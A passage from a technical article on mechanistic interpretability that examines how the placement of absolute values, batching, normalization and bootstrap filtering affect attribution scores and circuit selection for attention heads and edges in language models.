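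Normalizing scores to compare heads across layers can also give high ranks to heads whose scores come from small errors. Michel and colleagues divide each head's score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer. If all 16 heads in a layer score 0.01 because of small errors, dividing by 0.04 raises each score to 0.25. If one head in another layer scores 1 and the other 15 score 0.2, dividing by 1.26 lowers those 15 scores to 0.16. These 15 heads then rank below the heads that scored 0.01, although their original scores were 20 times as high.

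### Where the absolute value goes

A head score adds up products over vector elements, token positions and examples, and the absolute value can go at any stage. Terms that we add before taking it can still cancel, and terms that we add afterwards can't. If $a_{x,t}$ is the score of example $x$ at position $t$, then

$$\Big|\sum_x\sum_t a_{x,t}\Big| \;\le\; \sum_x\Big|\sum_t a_{x,t}\Big| \;\le\; \sum_x\sum_t |a_{x,t}|.$$

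Moving the absolute value further inside the sums can only raise the score, and it raises some heads' scores far more than others.

#### Vector elements

Taking the absolute value of each element's product is hard to justify because the score then depends on the choice of axes, although the head's effect doesn't. In the earlier example of a head whose two products are +1 and −1, the absolute values add up to 2. If we rotate the axes so that one points along the change, both products become zero, and so does their absolute sum.

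This choice also inflates noise more than any other. Suppose a head's output has 64 elements whose products are independent and vary equally around zero. Summing the absolute values of the products gives a score eight times as high as taking the absolute value of their sum.

#### Token positions

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) tested how much cancellation between positions matters for edges in GPT-2 Small on the names task. They ranked the edges once with absolute values taken at each position before summing, and once with absolute values taken only after summing over positions. As a control, they ranked the edges with the same method on different subsets of the data.

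| Part of the ranking | Edges that differ | Edges that differ in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% |

The differences are well above the control, so cancellation between positions affects even the highest-ranked edges. Nanda found similar results on this task with and without separate positions, but he compared heads, and a head's edges can change rank without changing the head's rank.

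The table doesn't show which ranking is better. If we patch an edge at every position together, effects at different positions really can offset each other, so summing the signed scores is right. Taking absolute values at each position can also overrate edges that have small effects at many positions. An edge that scores 0.06 at each of 20 positions gets a total of 1.2, more than an edge that scores 1 at a single position. When Haklay and colleagues replaced the sum of absolute values with their maximum, 17.5% of the top 1% of edges changed, compared with 3.6% in the control.

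They avoid both problems by treating the same edge at different positions as separate edges. On a task where GPT-2 Small completes a year with a later one, this produced circuits (sets of edges that carry out a task) with orders of magnitude fewer edges that reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. For prompts of different lengths, they label stretches of text by role, such as "subject", and match the labels across prompts. But their score sums signed values within each stretch and then averages these signed sums over the examples, so effects that change sign between examples still cancel.

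#### Examples and batches

Michel and colleagues' formula takes one absolute value per example, but what counts as an example varies. For a sentence classifier, it is one sentence with one loss. For a language model, it may be a 1,000-token passage whose loss is averaged over 1,000 predictions. If a head helps with half of these predictions and hurts the rest, its effects can cancel before the formula takes the absolute value, leaving a score close to zero for the passage.

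Batching can cause the same problem by accident. Programs usually process several examples together, and if we take the absolute value only after averaging a batch, the examples' scores can cancel. Averaging a batch of 16 independent examples divides the standard deviation by four.

| Absolute value taken | Variable head | Steady head |
|---|---|---|
| For each example | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| After averaging batches of 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
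| After averaging batches of 3 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| After averaging batches of 16 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The order of the two heads reverses at a batch size of three, so someone who changes the batch size to fit a smaller GPU could get a different ranking from the same model and data. If the variable head's scores are mostly error, larger batches happen to improve the ranking, but if the head has real effects that differ between examples, larger batches hide those effects.

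In code, only the order of operations differs. Here, `out` is a head's output for a batch, and `grad` is the gradient of the summed loss with respect to `out`. Both are indexed by example, token and vector element.

```python
products = out * grad

per_element = products.abs().sum()
per_example = products.sum(dim=(1, 2)).abs().sum()
per_batch   = products.sum().abs()
```

Only `per_example` matches the formula. The mistake is especially easy to make with a mask gate. If all the examples in a batch share one gate, its gradient is already the sum over the batch, so taking the absolute value gives `per_batch`. To get separate gradients, we can give each example its own gate or use a batch size of one.

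JadAllah and colleagues don't make clear which version they used. Their formula has one absolute value per example. In the text, they describe multiplying outputs and gradients element by element, summing over the batch, the sequence and the vector elements, and taking an absolute value, but they don't specify whether they take it before the sum (`per_element`) or after (`per_batch`). Neither order matches the formula. Their pruning results show that the score they computed was useful, but we can't attribute those results to a particular placement of the absolute value.

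Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of the estimate for each pair of prompts before averaging, so the variable head's AtP score approaches 0.80 even if every estimate is exact. Their formal definition applies the absolute value after averaging, which makes the head's contribution 0.

### Keeping more than one number

Much of the difficulty comes from reducing a head's scores to a single number. We can get several other numbers from the same per-example scores with almost no extra computation. The table gives them for the two heads, using expected values for 100 examples.

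| | Variable head | Steady head |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.10 |
| Standard error of the mean | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Positive part | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Negative part | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The mean and standard deviation together distinguish a steady effect from a variable one. A researcher pruning for average loss can look mainly at the mean, while one looking for heads with special roles can also patch heads with a large standard deviation.

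To get the positive part, we replace every negative score with zero and average over all the examples. To get the negative part, we replace every positive score with zero and average the absolute values over all the examples. The positive part minus the negative part is the signed mean, and their sum is the mean absolute score. For the variable head, the two parts are equal, which suggests that it has equally large effects in both directions. But symmetrical errors would produce the same two numbers, so they can't show whether these effects are real.

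The standard error measures how precisely we know the mean. The steady head's mean is 50 standard errors from zero, so we can be confident of its sign. The variable head's mean is close to zero, but the head may still be important because its effects on individual examples may be large. With enough data, even a tiny mean can become statistically significant. If a head's scores have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1, 10,000 examples put the mean ten standard errors from zero.

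Squaring the scores, as Fisher-based pruning does, also prevents cancellation, but it favors variable heads even more than taking absolute values does. The mean squared score is 1 for the variable head and 0.26 for the steady one.

If the error comes from the choice of replacement, we can remove some of it by scoring each clean prompt with two independent replacements and averaging the product of the two scores. If the errors are independent with mean zero, the products average to zero when the true effect is zero, whereas the squares of single scores would not. When the effect is +1 on some prompts and −1 on others, the products average to 1, so real effects of opposite sign don't cancel. Some linearisation error remains because both scores use the same gradient from the clean run.

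### Selecting edges with a consistent sign

Another approach is to keep only components whose scores have a reliable sign. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tried this in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, their entry to a competition based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which compares methods for finding circuits. They scored edges with EAP-IG, a version of edge attribution that averages gradients over several points between the two prompts. Across ten samples of the data, 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 on the names task scored positive in some samples and negative in others, as did 6.5% of the edges in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

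They filtered these edges by bootstrapping, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular examples in a dataset. From a dataset of $N$ examples, they drew $N$ examples at random, allowing repeats, and recomputed the score of every edge. After ten such draws, they calculated an interval around each edge's mean score $\mu_e$:

$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{10}}$$

Here $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the ten scores. They kept an edge only if the whole interval was on one side of a fixed threshold.

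This interval is about a third as wide as an ordinary 95% interval, and its coverage is roughly 46%. The standard deviation of bootstrap means already estimates the standard error, so it shouldn't be divided by $\sqrt{10}$. Because of that division, more draws would narrow the interval further without adding any data. With a threshold of zero, an edge whose true mean is zero would pass the filter about half the time. The filter therefore removes the least stable edges but doesn't establish the sign of those it keeps.

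Nikankin and colleagues also tried reserving a minimum share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filling the rest by absolute value. They call this share the positive-negative ratio. Their methods and the standard one all take the absolute value after averaging over the data, so an edge with large effects of opposite sign can still score close to zero.

The benchmark's circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when a circuit does the task well. Its circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when a circuit behaves like the full model, including the model's mistakes. The table shows validation results for the standard selection, the bootstrap filter and the reserved share of positive edges.

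| Model and task | CPR, standard | CPR, bootstrap | CMD, standard | CMD, bootstrap | CMD, reserved share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.022 |
| Qwen-2.5, names | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 | 0.022 |
| Gemma-2, names | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.061 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 | 0.148 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 0.106 |
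| Gemma-2, science questions | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.055 |

The bootstrap filter improved CPR in all six cases, but it made CMD worse in four, and on the names task in Qwen-2.5 CMD became 11 times as large. A filter that favours edges with a reliable positive effect should help a circuit do the task well. To behave like the full model, a circuit also needs edges that work against the right answer, and perhaps some whose effect changes sign between examples. The filter may remove these sign-changing edges even when their effects are real.

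Reserving a share for positive edges improved CMD in three cases and worsened it in three. In their final test, Nikankin and colleagues combined the bootstrap filter for CPR and the reserved share for CMD with a different procedure for assembling the circuit, integer linear programming, which chooses all the edges together. Each combination beat the standard method in four of six cases, mostly by small margins. These results support choosing a method to suit the purpose of the circuit, but they don't show that sign consistency is a good general measure of importance.

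### How stable are the selected circuits?

Bootstrapping can also test a whole circuit. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples and repeated the entire search on each, using EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 over all models and tasks. Two circuits of the same size with that index share about 72% of their edges.

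They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is at least 0.8 (about 89% of edges shared) over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They also recommend reporting how much the circuit's accuracy varies. Reporting variation seems good practice for head rankings too, where we could report how often each head stays in the top ten.

How examples are combined can matter as much as which examples are chosen. Méloux and colleagues replaced the sum of the scores with their median on a year-completion task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, and the circuit's overlap with a reference circuit fell from 0.571 to 0.086. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% of the prompts, so they were equally accurate by this measure. However, they had only 16 and 10 edges, and changing a few edges in such small circuits greatly affects the overlap.

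A stable circuit can still be wrong, because an estimate that is wrong in the same way on every example will produce the same circuit from every sample. The absolute score of a useless head is also very stable once there are enough examples, because it settles at 0.80 times the standard deviation of the errors.

### Consistent direction and importance

If consistent effects were a good sign of importance, we might expect heads with consistent gradients to matter most. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, tested a version of this idea. They used 100 prompts for each task, with five paraphrases of each, and computed the gradient of the task loss with respect to every head's value and output matrices. After averaging over the paraphrases, they had one gradient vector $v_i$ per head for each prompt. From these they calculated two simple scores:

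$$\text{direction} = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}\Big\rVert, \qquad \text{magnitude} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert v_i\rVert^2.$$

The direction score is 1 if all the gradients point the same way, and about 0.1 if 100 gradients point in random directions. The magnitude score ignores direction, so contributions from different prompts can't cancel.

They then patched the top-ranked heads in GPT-2 Small with activations from corrupted prompts and measured how quickly this removed the behaviour. On four of six tasks, ranking by direction did no better than a random order for most numbers of patched heads, and sometimes did worse. Ranking by magnitude did about as well as a random order. Edge attribution and its variants did better than either ranking on all six tasks.

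The poor result for direction is understandable. Dividing each gradient by its length removes all information about size, so a head with a tiny gradient that always points the same way gets the highest possible score. This is a good reason to combine consistency with a measure of size.

The poor result for magnitude is weaker evidence about absolute gate scores. A gate gradient is the inner product of a head's output matrix with the gradient of that matrix, so only the gradient's component along the matrix contributes. If the matrix has entries (2, 1) and its gradient is (0.5, −1), the gate gradient is zero, but the magnitude score still counts the full length of the gradient. It can therefore be high for a head whose removal would have no first-order effect.

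Zhang and colleagues' method takes all the gradients for the attention heads in one layer and finds the few directions that account for 95% of their total squared length. A head's score is its share of these directions multiplied by a measure of how consistently the layer's gradients point the same way. On the six tasks, the resulting ranking did about as well as edge attribution or better, without needing corrupted prompts to compute the scores.

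Opposite gradients don't cancel when the method finds these directions, because $v$ and $-v$ lie along the same line and both add to the squared length along it. Errors that point in a different direction on each prompt are spread more thinly, so dropping the weakest directions should remove some of them. Absolute values treat both kinds of variation alike, because they are taken after each example's gradient has been reduced to a single number. The layer-wide factor still allows cancellation, so a layer whose gradients often reverse gets less credit. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, which have 144 heads each, and it is an open question whether it separates real variation from error in larger models.
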